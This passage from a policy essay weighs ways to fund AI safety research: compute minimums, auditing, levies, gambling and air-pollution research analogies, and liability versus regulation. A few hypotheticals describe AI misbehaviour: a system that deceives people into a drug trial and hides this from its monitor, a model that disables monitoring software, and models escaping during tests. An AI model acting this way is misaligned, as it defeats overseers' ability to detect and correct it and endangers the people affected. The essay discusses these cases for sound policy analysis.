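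A compute minimum of 10% would require this developer to give its safety teams an extra $250 million of computing if its total computing stayed the same. Some teams might have large experiments waiting, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Others might have to invent a use for the compute, and research that needs no computing would not help the company comply. A law could also set minimums for staff or money, but an auditor would then have to decide how much of an engineer's week was safety work, which can't be determined from chip logs.

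Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes. Developers have no common method for comparing their figures, and nobody independent has verified Anthropic's. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would monitor the measurements and check safety practices.

Auditors could use AI to handle the volume of records, as Anthropic did in another part of the exercise. To measure how far AI had automated its research, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, investigated how staff and AI systems did the work, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. A similar process could classify compute jobs far faster than people could. But auditors shouldn't rely solely on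 a developer's own model to determine whether the developer is obeying the law. They could run another company's model on the same records and have people examine the cases where the two models disagree, plus a random selection of the rest.

### Monitoring as a running cost

OpenAI's safety monitoring is an operating expense, but it could meet much of a research quota. Constantin reports that the monitoring covers the riskiest work and that its 20% overhead applies only to that work, not to all of OpenAI's compute.

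A developer might use 100 units of compute for research, including 5 for safety research. Monitoring half of this work at the same 20% overhead would use another 10 units. Counting the monitoring as safety research would raise the safety share from 5% to nearly 14% without any additional experiments.

Monitoring may prevent more harm in a given year than research does. A developer whose models are becoming more dangerous will probably need more monitoring anyway. If a mandate counted monitoring as safety research, the developer's safety share would rise as the danger grew, even if its alignment budget stayed the same.

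The logs could help an auditor separate monitoring from safety research, because Larsen and Dean list monitoring as its own type of job and link each monitoring entry to the work being monitored. Inventing a better monitor and testing whether a model can evade it would count as research, but running the finished monitor every day would not. Governments already make a similar distinction in their research statistics. The OECD's Frascati Manual, the usual international guide, counts work as research only if it seeks something new and its outcome is uncertain, among other conditions.

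Some cases would remain hard to classify. For example, engineers may learn a great deal about misaligned behaviour from a working monitor's alerts. An auditor could count the time and compute they spend analysing those alerts as safety research, but not the compute used to produce them.

### Can anyone check whether the research is good?

An auditor could classify every job correctly and still approve a year of worthless research. A project may have a clear safety purpose and use the right amount of compute, but address a question whose answer wouldn't help anyone.

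Developers and regulators might hope to use AI to judge the quality of research projects, since there would be too many for experts to read. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. A Claude model wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred choice.

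A human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the rerun doesn't establish that newer models are worse judges than Fable 5. But it makes it hard to argue that better general abilities had fixed the problem by November. None of these models should decide by itself whether a developer's research deserves credit.

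Human experts do better, but they matched the preferred choice only 77% of the time, even though Baig and colleagues selected these cases because people felt sure about them. A majority vote of three experts would raise that to about 87% if their mistakes were independent. That is unlikely, because safety researchers read the same papers and often share the same views. Even when experts agree, they may be wrong, since a whole field can prefer an approach that later fails.

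AI models do much better when an experiment produces a result that a computer can score. *TasteVal* (2026) compared models with 24 experts at designing experiments. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each was paid to spend 4–16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget and AI coding assistant as the models. The strongest model beat the standard set by the best human attempt.

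If a developer reports that a new method makes a model harder to trick into helping criminals, an auditor could probably have an AI system rerun the experiment to test the claim. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls problems like this "number-go-up tasks" and suggests leaving more of them to AI. People would still have to choose which numbers are worth improving and judge questions that are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

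A mandate that gave credit only for measurable results would push developers towards easier problems. AI agents could run thousands of small experiments, improve a score slightly each time and use up the required compute. The work might be genuine and still leave the most dangerous gaps unaddressed. It would also look better in an audit than a failed two-year attempt to understand deception, even if the failed attempt taught researchers more.

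An auditor can reasonably refuse credit for a project with no stated safety question, no competent staff or no record of what happened. Ranking the serious projects is much harder, even for experienced researchers. Requiring developers to publish their methods and results would let other scientists find weaknesses that the auditor missed.

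## Could a levy on AI developers pay for public safety research?

With a levy, an outside fund chooses the research projects instead of the developers. An auditor then only has to check how much each developer owes, which is much easier than deciding which of its projects count as safety research.

In the earlier four-developer example, no developer would fund the $2 billion research programme alone, because the programme would save each of them only $1 billion. A levy of $0.5 billion on each would cover the cost and leave every developer $0.5 billion better off. No developer could avoid its share by waiting for the others to pay.

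The levy is worth its cost only if the fund chooses research that is likely to work and the results reach everyone who needs them. If the programme had a 50% chance of working, the expected saving would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion, the same as the programme's cost. The saving would also be $2 billion if the programme worked but only two of the four developers learned the method. If the programme had a 50% chance of working and only two developers would learn the method, the levy would cost $1 billion more than the expected saving.

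A fund can mostly prevent grantees from withholding their results by making publication a condition of its grants. Choosing good proposals is harder, since even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which ones are promising. A legislature could divide the money among several funds with different judges, so that an idea one fund rejects has a chance at another.

### What to charge

The quantity a levy is charged on, called its base, needs to be easy to measure and hard to hide. Profit is a poor choice because a fast-growing developer may report none for years. The table shows four alternatives for a hypothetical developer that must pay $0.5 billion a year. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes.

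| Base | Yearly amount | Rate that raises $0.5 billion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | $50 billion | 1% | Misses models the company uses only for its own work |
| Chips bought | $25 billion | 2% | Also charges buyers who have nothing to do with frontier AI |
| Training compute | $5 billion | 10% | The company can train its models in another country |
| Tokens sold | 5 quadrillion | 10 cents per million | Costs cheap models far more, relative to their price |

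The token charge would add 20% to the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million tokens, but only 0.4% to the price of one that costs $25. A tax on the value of tokens avoids this problem and works much like a tax on revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that revenue is a better base than a token count because it rises with the value that AI companies collect from their customers.

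Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for taxing tokens at the point of sale. A tax authority could first check a company's token counts from outside, then apply rates based on norms, and finally inspect the company's own systems. They acknowledge that each stage still has many technical problems, and that a tax on computing operations may turn out to be better.

A charge on chips would be easy to collect because only a few companies design the most advanced ones. But a weather service or a university would pay it too unless the law exempted them, and chips bought before the levy began would not be covered.

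A charge on training compute most directly targets the companies building new frontier models. It would also slow capability research a little by making it more expensive. As in Gan's model, the delay gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better products. A levy on revenue would probably affect customers through higher prices instead. Revenue is the better base for a steady research income, unless the government also wants to slow development, in which case training compute is better.

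A levy set as a percentage of revenue has an advantage over OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge because the money grows with the company. But the money could grow faster than the number of good projects to fund. If the four developers' combined revenue tripled, a levy that raised $2 billion would raise $6 billion. To avoid this, the law could instead set the research budget first and divide the bill among the developers.

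### New York's bill for its oversight office

New York will soon charge large AI developers to fund its oversight office, though not to fund research. The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate divides the office's costs among them in "pro rata shares", but gives no basis for calculating them, such as revenue or compute. From 1 January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid its share and filed a disclosure statement.

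The office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement. If a company doesn't pay on time, the office can charge it a penalty equal to the amount it owes.

The sums will probably be small. If the office cost $20 million a year and ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $2 million. But the state will have a list of the companies that owe money, a body to collect it and a legal ban on operating without paying. A legislature that wanted a research levy could add a research budget to what developers already pay.

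However, a state research levy might not last if Congress overrides state AI laws. Pozza and colleagues note that the RAISE Act conflicts with the Trump administration's push for a single federal approach to AI.

### Proposals for a safety research fund

The Stanford economist Jones ends *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025) by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't suggest a rate. Most of his paper estimates how much a society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone.

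Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In his main case, he assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, that precautions could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years.

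His test for whether to spend anything at all is roughly

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years available and *W* is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is clearly worthwhile. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

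Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the precautions hardly worked. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly 170 times what the thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

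These figures are a good argument for spending much more than now, as long as the precautions work at all. But a legislature can't use them to set the rate of a levy, because Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, and nobody has measured this for alignment research. His precautions also include more than research, and research alone could hardly use $310 billion a year.

Weil proposes paying part of the punitive damages from AI lawsuits into an AI safety fund, which would require legislation. The developer would pay the same total, but some of the money would go to research that might prevent the next accident instead of to the plaintiff. The fund's income would be very irregular. In the earlier example of a $10 billion award, a half share would bring in $5 billion, but there was only a 10% chance of any award. Several American states already take a share of some punitive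 awards, and the two sides can avoid paying it by settling before a verdict.

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose tax penalties that escalate when developers don't comply with safety requirements, with the revenue going to public safety research. Careless companies would pay the most, but the fund would receive little if the penalties got companies to comply. Trout's proposed fee would provide steadier income because every developer would pay it before training a large model, but it would be much harder to calculate than a share of revenue.

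### AI taxes that would pay for something else

Politicians have put far more effort into taxing AI to help workers than to fund safety research. In August 2026 the US representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill that would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The revenue option also covers some transactions between affiliated companies, which would make it harder to hide sales inside a corporate group.

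Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have proposed AI taxes that would partly benefit workers. According to the Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would pay for apprenticeships, a safety net for displaced workers and better energy and water systems.

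Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, to be "redistributed in some way". According to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), in June 2026 he also proposed taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Neither idea is a safety research levy, but supporters of such a levy could fairly cite them as evidence that a leading developer would accept a tax of this size.

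*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the subject because it gives three reasons to tax the industry, one of which is to provide a steady income for AI oversight. But a regulator could use that money to hire inspectors without funding any research.

A safety fund could still receive part of a tax meant for workers. If the four developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, and a third of that would pay for the $2 billion programme. But if AI did cause mass unemployment, politicians looking for more money would be tempted to divert the research share.

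### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently replaced gambling companies' voluntary payments with a compulsory levy that pays for research. Companies used to choose how much to give to charities that funded research and treatment, and the UK government says some gave as little as £1 a year. The campaign group Gambling with Lives says in *Statutory levy announced by the Government* that the industry was giving less than £10 million a year when the group was founded.

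Since April 2025, every licensed gambling operator has had to pay the levy, apart from the National Lottery and companies that would owe less than £10. Most pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, roughly what they keep after paying out winnings. Online operators pay the highest rate. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money. The first year raised just under £120 million, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*.

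Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, runs the research programme and expects to spend about £20–25 million a year on it until 2030. By August 2026 it had funded a national research centre, 19 research partnerships and more than 30 quick reviews of existing evidence. The National Academies started much more slowly with the Deepwater Horizon money. It is too early to know whether the UKRI research has reduced any harm.

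Only a fifth of the gambling levy goes to research, and the rest goes to other good causes. At the levy's top rate of 1.1%, an AI developer with $50 billion of revenue would pay $550 million. With the same split, the research fund would receive $110 million of that, well short of the $0.5 billion in the example.

The government said in the Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* that the gambling industry has no say over how the money is spent. Critics still worried about the industry's influence. When UKRI invited bids for the £10 million research centre, it required partnerships with organisations outside universities and listed "industry" as one option. Will Prochaska, a campaigner against gambling adverts, complained that the research themes could have come from the gambling companies. He said the industry has always been more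 comfortable with studies of what makes individual gamblers vulnerable than with studies of its own products and advertising.

UKRI replied that it didn't require anyone to work with gambling companies and would allow it only where it was essential to a project. It revised the details of the call seven times in about two months, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025).

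AI developers could have a similar preference. They might welcome research on how criminals misuse models, where the problem is the user, and be less keen on research into whether a model is too dangerous to release. A levy stops them withdrawing funding from work they dislike, but they could still influence a fund through its advisers or by cooperating only with researchers whose questions suit them.

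Some academics wanted UKRI to exclude researchers who had recently taken money from industry-funded charities. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, objected that this would rule out nearly every established gambling researcher. A strict ban would have the same problem in AI safety, where many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. A fund could let these researchers apply for grants but keep anyone with a current financial interest off the committees that award the money.

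### The Health Effects Institute

American regulators and vehicle makers dealt with a similar problem of trust in 1980, when they set up the Health Effects Institute to study how air pollution harms people. Each side had reason to doubt research that the other had paid for. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the worldwide vehicle industry have usually each paid about half of the institute's core budget. The companies contribute voluntarily rather than through a levy.

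The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors for approval, according to a presentation by the institute. One committee chooses studies through open competition. The other reviews the finished work, and the institute publishes every result with the reviewers' commentary.

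GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US government's audit office, reported that officials from both the EPA and the industry considered the research credible and objective. The EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar, and rated at least 44% of the work as highly relevant to its current decisions. These opinions came from the research's funders, but agreement between two opposing sides is good evidence that the studies were credible.

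The Health Effects Institute's budget has been less secure than its independence. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015–2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The EPA's current five-year grant, which began in September 2025, is worth $15 million, according to the grants database HigherGov. The EPA's funding has therefore fallen from $5 million to $3 million a year.

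According to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the EPA gave the air pollution programme $4.3 million in the year to June 2024, and industry gave about $5.3 million. A year later the EPA gave $2.2 million while industry gave almost the same as before, so the EPA's share of their combined funding fell from 45% to 30%. The EPA also paid the institute $5.1 million for separate research on energy. A compulsory levy would not depend on yearly budgets, and the committees could work in the same way.

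An AI fund would need to move faster than the institute, which expects to invite applications about once a year and choose four to eight studies each time. That pace suits research on the long-term effects of exhaust fumes, but an AI developer may release several new models before the first grant arrives. An AI fund could keep the separate committees and accept proposals all year.

### Keeping the money for research

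Governments don't always spend the money from an earmarked charge on its original purpose. The United States charged nuclear power companies for decades to fund a permanent waste storage site. The site never opened, and tens of billions of dollars remained unspent when the government stopped collecting the fee in 2014 after a court ruling. American tobacco companies have paid states billions of dollars a year under a 1998 settlement, and most states have spent only a small part of the money on reducing smoking.

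Britain has reserved its gambling levy for tackling gambling harm. A programme board monitors how the money is spent, according to a ministerial statement by Murray (2025), and the responsible department will report on the finances every year. For AI, a law could go further by sending the money directly to an independent trust, so that no legislature had to approve its spending each year. This would make the money harder to divert to other uses, but it would also make the trust harder to correct if it funded poor research, so the law would need to let a court or an auditor intervene.

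A government could respect the earmark and still reduce total safety funding by cutting its other safety grants. If a levy raised $2 billion a year and philanthropists decided their money was now more useful elsewhere, the field could also lose a large part of the $1.85 billion they expect to give in 2026. Developers might cut their own safety teams too, reasoning that they had already paid. In that case the levy would still produce more public research, but total spending on safety research would rise by much less than the amount raised.

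### Finding enough good research

Existing public programmes are small compared with AI developers' spending. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million (roughly $36 million), which would cover about eight hours of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. UKRI's gambling programme will spend around four times as much as the Alignment Project over five years, although the Institute also does research in-house.

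Developers contribute to the Alignment Project voluntarily, as gambling companies did under Britain's old system, but a public body runs the fund, as in the new system. A levy would let Britain keep the fund under public management without depending on voluntary contributions.

It is unclear whether the field could use $2 billion more a year. That sum would pay for more than 1,300 university awards of the size that AI Forge offers. There may not be that many good proposals, or enough qualified people to judge them. If the fund hired 200 researchers from developers' safety teams at higher salaries, their results would become public but the amount of research would barely change.

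Gambling research had the same shortage. McAlaney was surprised by how few researchers Britain had, and thought some avoided the subject because industry money might damage their reputation. He hoped public funding would attract them. UKRI has put part of its budget into training early-career researchers. An AI fund could do the same, and some computer scientists who don't want to work for a frontier developer might prefer its grants.

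The levy could start small. On $200 billion of combined revenue, a rate that rose from 0.1% to 1% over five years would raise $0.2 billion at first and $2 billion at the end. But a slow start is risky if dangerous systems arrive soon, and early safety spending does the most good in Gan's model. The fund could spend more of its early money on compute for researchers who already have good projects, because buying it takes far less time than training scientists.

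### Access to frontier models

A university can buy a car and measure its exhaust without the manufacturer's permission, but most outside researchers can only send a frontier model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. This lets them test how often the model gives dangerous advice, but not study what happens inside it, compare versions from different stages of training or change how it learns.

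Researchers can do all of this on models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and enough information about the training. A method for detecting deception in such a model might work on others too. But if the most dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable models, researchers without access to them would be studying the wrong systems. They would also struggle to convince a developer that a finding applied to its latest product.

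Developers have begun to give a few outsiders access, as in OpenAI's pilot with four assessment organisations. These arrangements are voluntary and mainly concern assessment. The RAISE Act requires large developers to say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to give evaluators or researchers access.

A levy law could require developers to let approved, levy-funded researchers run experiments inside the developers' own secure systems, so that the model weights stayed there. It could also let a developer pay part of its levy in compute and staff time. This would help researchers who mainly need access, but someone would have to value these contributions, and the developer would have good reason to overstate their worth. An independent committee should choose the researchers, since a developer could otherwise exclude those it expected to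 be critical.

Wider access makes theft and leaks more likely, so a fund might give deep access to only a few teams and have the others work on published models. Developers could reasonably ask for time to fix a dangerous flaw before researchers describe it publicly, but the delay would need a fixed limit, or the flaw might stay secret indefinitely.

### Developers that move abroad

A developer could avoid a levy on training compute by training its models in another country, but it would have much more trouble avoiding a levy on sales to local customers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a British levy on revenue earned in Britain raises the same amount wherever the servers are. Irwin and colleagues likewise want to charge AI where people use it. Foreign developers would then pay on the same terms as domestic ones.

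The company might still try to move its revenue. A British subsidiary could collect $1 billion from customers and pay $900 million to a sister company in a low-tax country as a licence fee. If the levy applied only to what was left, a 1% rate would raise $1 million instead of $10 million. The levy would have to apply to the full $1 billion, and the law would have to include rules against artificial prices between related companies.

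Britain's experience with a similar tax suggests that a levy probably wouldn't drive AI developers away. In 2020 it introduced a 2% tax on the British revenue of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. Google and Amazon kept operating there and passed costs on to advertisers and sellers. A 1% research levy would give developers even less reason to leave a large market.

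Pressure from other governments may be a greater obstacle. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues list the risk that powerful AI countries will block token taxes as a problem to solve. Most leading developers are American, so a US levy would avoid that conflict and reach most of the industry.

A levy on revenue or on tokens sold raises nothing when a business downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers, because the business pays the developer nothing. A 1% levy would push few customers towards free models. But if those models took over much of the market, the fund would lose income even as AI use grew, and a charge on chips would then be more dependable.

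## What happens when liability and direct funding apply together?

Strict liability gives developers a reason to use new safety methods, but it may not persuade anyone to pay for inventing them. A levy can fund that work but doesn't make any developer use the results, so a government might want both. The two policies can also conflict, for example if a developer that has met a spending requirement no longer has to pay for accidents.

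### Four factors for choosing between them

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with rules that apply before any accident. Four factors determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

The first factor mostly favours liability. A developer knows its own models far better than a regulator does, so it can better choose between two projects that would make them safer. That advantage is smaller for unsolved alignment problems, because nobody knows which approach will work. A public body that receives incident reports from every developer may also know things that no single company does.

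The next two factors favour direct funding for the worst risks. No developer could pay for a $5 trillion disaster, and victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model.

Either policy could be cheaper to run. Liability costs little until someone is hurt, but lawsuits are expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. A spending mandate needs auditing every year, though auditing a handful of frontier developers would probably cost little compared with the research.

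Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct controls as well. By the same reasoning, liability can deal with a chatbot's bad legal advice, but research to prevent disasters needs direct funding. The four factors leave out knowledge spillovers, which strengthen the case for direct funding.

### A minimum that liability can build on

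A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows when it is worthwhile to use liability and regulation together. In the model, a regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets the same minimum level of care for all of them. The companies know their own risks but expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause.

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion a year on research, and the safer one's expected harm is $1 billion while the riskier one's is $9 billion. Doubling a developer's research halves its expected harm. The best spending would be $1 billion for the safer developer and $3 billion for the riskier one. A regulator that had to set one figure for both, without liability, would choose about $2.2 billion. The table shows the total yearly cost of research and expected harm.

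| Share of the harm developers expect to pay for | Liability alone | Best minimum alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $8.0bn | $8.9bn | $8.0bn, with no minimum needed |
| Half | $8.5bn | $8.9bn | $8.4bn, with a $1bn minimum |
| A quarter | $10.0bn | $8.9bn | $8.9bn, with a $2.2bn minimum |

In the middle row, liability alone would lead the safer developer to spend about $0.7 billion and the riskier one about $2.1 billion. A $1 billion minimum makes the safer developer spend more and doesn't affect the riskier one. The minimum can therefore be much lower than it would have to be without liability. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that the minimum alone determines what both developers spend.

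The same developer may expect to pay for nearly all the harm from a faulty coding agent but only a small share of the harm from a disaster. The required minimum funding for research on disaster risks should therefore be about as high as it would be without liability.

Shavell also considered a regulator that has information about the danger that companies lack. If companies underestimate the risk, they will spend too little under liability alone, and a higher minimum can correct this.

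### Guessing what a court will require

Combining the two can help even when companies can pay in full and victims always sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied companies that face a negligence rule but don't know how much care a court will expect.

Extra care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court will find the company negligent. If the company can predict the court's standard fairly well, the second effect is strong, and the company may take more care than is worthwhile. If it has little idea what the court will expect, a bit more care hardly changes its chances in court, and it may take too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with this kind of uncertainty, and frontier AI is at least as uncertain.

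In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks a court is equally likely to expect it to spend $0, $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion or $4 billion on safety research. The developer pays for an accident only if it spent less than the court expects.

| Research | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, no legal minimum | Developer's expected cost, $1bn minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
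| $0 | $4.0bn | $4.0bn | $3.20bn | Not allowed |
| $1bn | $2.2bn | $3.2bn | $2.32bn | $2.65bn |
| $2bn | $1.0bn | $3.0bn | $2.40bn | $2.50bn |
| $3bn | $0.7bn | $3.7bn | $3.14bn | $3.18bn |
| $4bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | $4.00bn | $4.00bn |

Society would do best with $2 billion of research, but without a legal minimum the developer spends $1 billion. A minimum of $1 billion raises its spending to $2 billion, even though it was already spending that much. The developer now knows that no court will accept less than $1 billion, so its chance of losing in court if it spends exactly that rises from 60% to 75%, and it has reason to spend more.

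Kolstad and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum below the ideal level of care when negligence also applies. They warn that a minimum makes matters worse if companies already take too much care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), a comment on the article, later completed the argument by adding one assumption.

For AI, the result depends on courts taking research into account at all and on developers expecting courts to demand more than the $1 billion minimum. If developers thought courts would accept the minimum as reasonable care, they would spend no more than that. Strict liability doesn't produce this effect, because the developer pays regardless of what the court thinks of its research.

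### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Legal scholars disagree about which policy to rely on most. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give liability an important but secondary role. They would use it to fill the gap until proper regulation exists and to support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

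The best argument for regulation is that liability does least to restrain the developers that most underestimate the danger, while the effect of a rule that applies to every developer doesn't depend on what the developers' executives believe. Regulation can also address harms too large for a company to pay for.

Weil, replying to them, gives liability the central role. He argues that regulators can make companies adopt existing precautions but have few ways to make them look for new ones. Nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability, so no list of precautions would be enough. A strictly liable developer gains from any discovery that reduces the harm it has to pay for.

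Weil adds that regulators also have to estimate the risk, with less evidence than a jury has. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a dangerous drug trial and hides this from the system monitoring it. A jury would know that the system was capable of such deception, but a regulator setting rules beforehand might not.

Weil's argument works well against a fixed list of precautions but not against a levy, which can fund the search for precautions nobody has thought of. His case for liability is strongest for research on a developer's own products, where the developer can pay for the accidents and knows most about the faults. For disasters that no developer could pay for, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument. Weil would use compulsory insurance to counter executives' overconfidence, but today's insurers cover only a small part of the losses from such disasters.

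### When following the rules is a defence

By default, American courts treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Breaking the rule is much stronger evidence of negligence, and is sometimes conclusive. Kierans and colleagues point out that even voluntary AI standards can influence what a court considers reasonable.

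A spending mandate would probably affect negligence cases even if the law didn't mention them, because a developer that had spent only half the required amount would look careless. But the injured person would still have to show that the missing research would have prevented the accident, which would be close to impossible if the accident stemmed from an unsolved alignment problem.

A legislature could go further and make compliance with the funding requirement a complete defence to liability. Suppose a strictly liable developer would spend $500 million on research to avoid $1 billion of damages. If the law required only $200 million and excused any developer that spent it from liability, the developer would lose its financial reason to spend the other $300 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such defences discourage companies from doing more than the rules require, and could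 entrench current safety practices while the science is still at an early stage.

A weaker protection would make the court presume that a compliant developer took reasonable care, but let the injured person prove otherwise. This preserves some of the incentive to do more than the mandate requires. Under strict liability, the simplest approach is for the mandate to have no effect on damages.

### Immunity in exchange for safety work

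Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one, and each body would audit its members every year. In return, members couldn't be sued for injuries that other people caused by misusing their models.

Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks holding developers responsible for every misuse of AI would be just as unreasonable. The comparison is weaker where a model could have detected and refused a criminal's request.

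His list of possible safeguards includes research on alignment and ways of controlling models, so a private body could require its members to fund research. How much they would fund depends on how much the body requires in exchange for immunity. Suppose a developer expects to pay $400 million a year in damages for misuse, and $100 million of research would cut that to $200 million. Outside the scheme, it would fund the research and expect to pay $300 million in total. If certification required $250 million of research and exempted the developer from all the damages, it would join, and its research spending would rise from $100 million to $250 million. But if a rival body offered the same immunity for $50 million of research, the developer would choose that one and spend half as much on research as it would outside the scheme.

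Ball's answer to this competition between standards bodies is that the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored its members' failures, and every developer it covered would lose immunity. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lenient body. The threat is credible for small bodies, but a government might hesitate to revoke a licence if that would remove protection from most of the industry at once.

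The immunity wouldn't cover reckless behaviour or harm to outsiders from a model that escaped during a developer's own tests. Developers would therefore keep some liability for misalignment but lose most of their liability for misuse, so the exchange would weaken the incentive for misuse research more than for alignment research.

Ball would also consider limiting full immunity to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Developers would still face large claims, including some too large for them to pay. But many small cases would then never reach a court, which would conflict with Weil's plan to use punitive damages in small accidents to make developers pay for the disasters they risked.

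*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that liability does little to prevent catastrophes because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If so, giving developers immunity from liability for catastrophes would reduce safety research only slightly, and requirements attached to the immunity could produce more of it.

### Findings that end up in court

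A law that makes developers publish their safety research may help people sue them. Suppose a developer reports that its model sometimes disables monitoring software, releases the model anyway, and the model then disables a customer's monitoring software. The report shows that the developer knew of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of such evidence could stop companies from investigating or recording risks. Strict liability reduces this fear but doesn't remove it, because the report could still help prove that the model caused the harm or that the developer was reckless.

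Documents can also help a developer. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to lawsuits. An AI developer that found, recorded and fixed a flaw would benefit from its records. If it found a flaw nobody could fix, it would have to delay the model or accept that its own research might be used against it.

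Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate risks and treating the investigation as evidence of care. Another option is to adapt a rule from aviation. American law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can gather the same facts in other ways. A similar rule could cover research that developers must publish. It shouldn't cover the underlying test results, or a developer could keep damaging evidence out of court by putting it in a research report.

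Published findings also affect other developers. A warning in one company's paper makes the danger easier for its rivals to foresee, and a cheap new safeguard makes it harder for them to defend not using it. In a 1932 case, an American court held a tugboat's owners responsible for not having a working radio, even though most tugboats lacked one. If a levy paid to develop a comparable AI safeguard, the threat of lawsuits would give every developer a reason to adopt it.

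### The Oil Pollution Act

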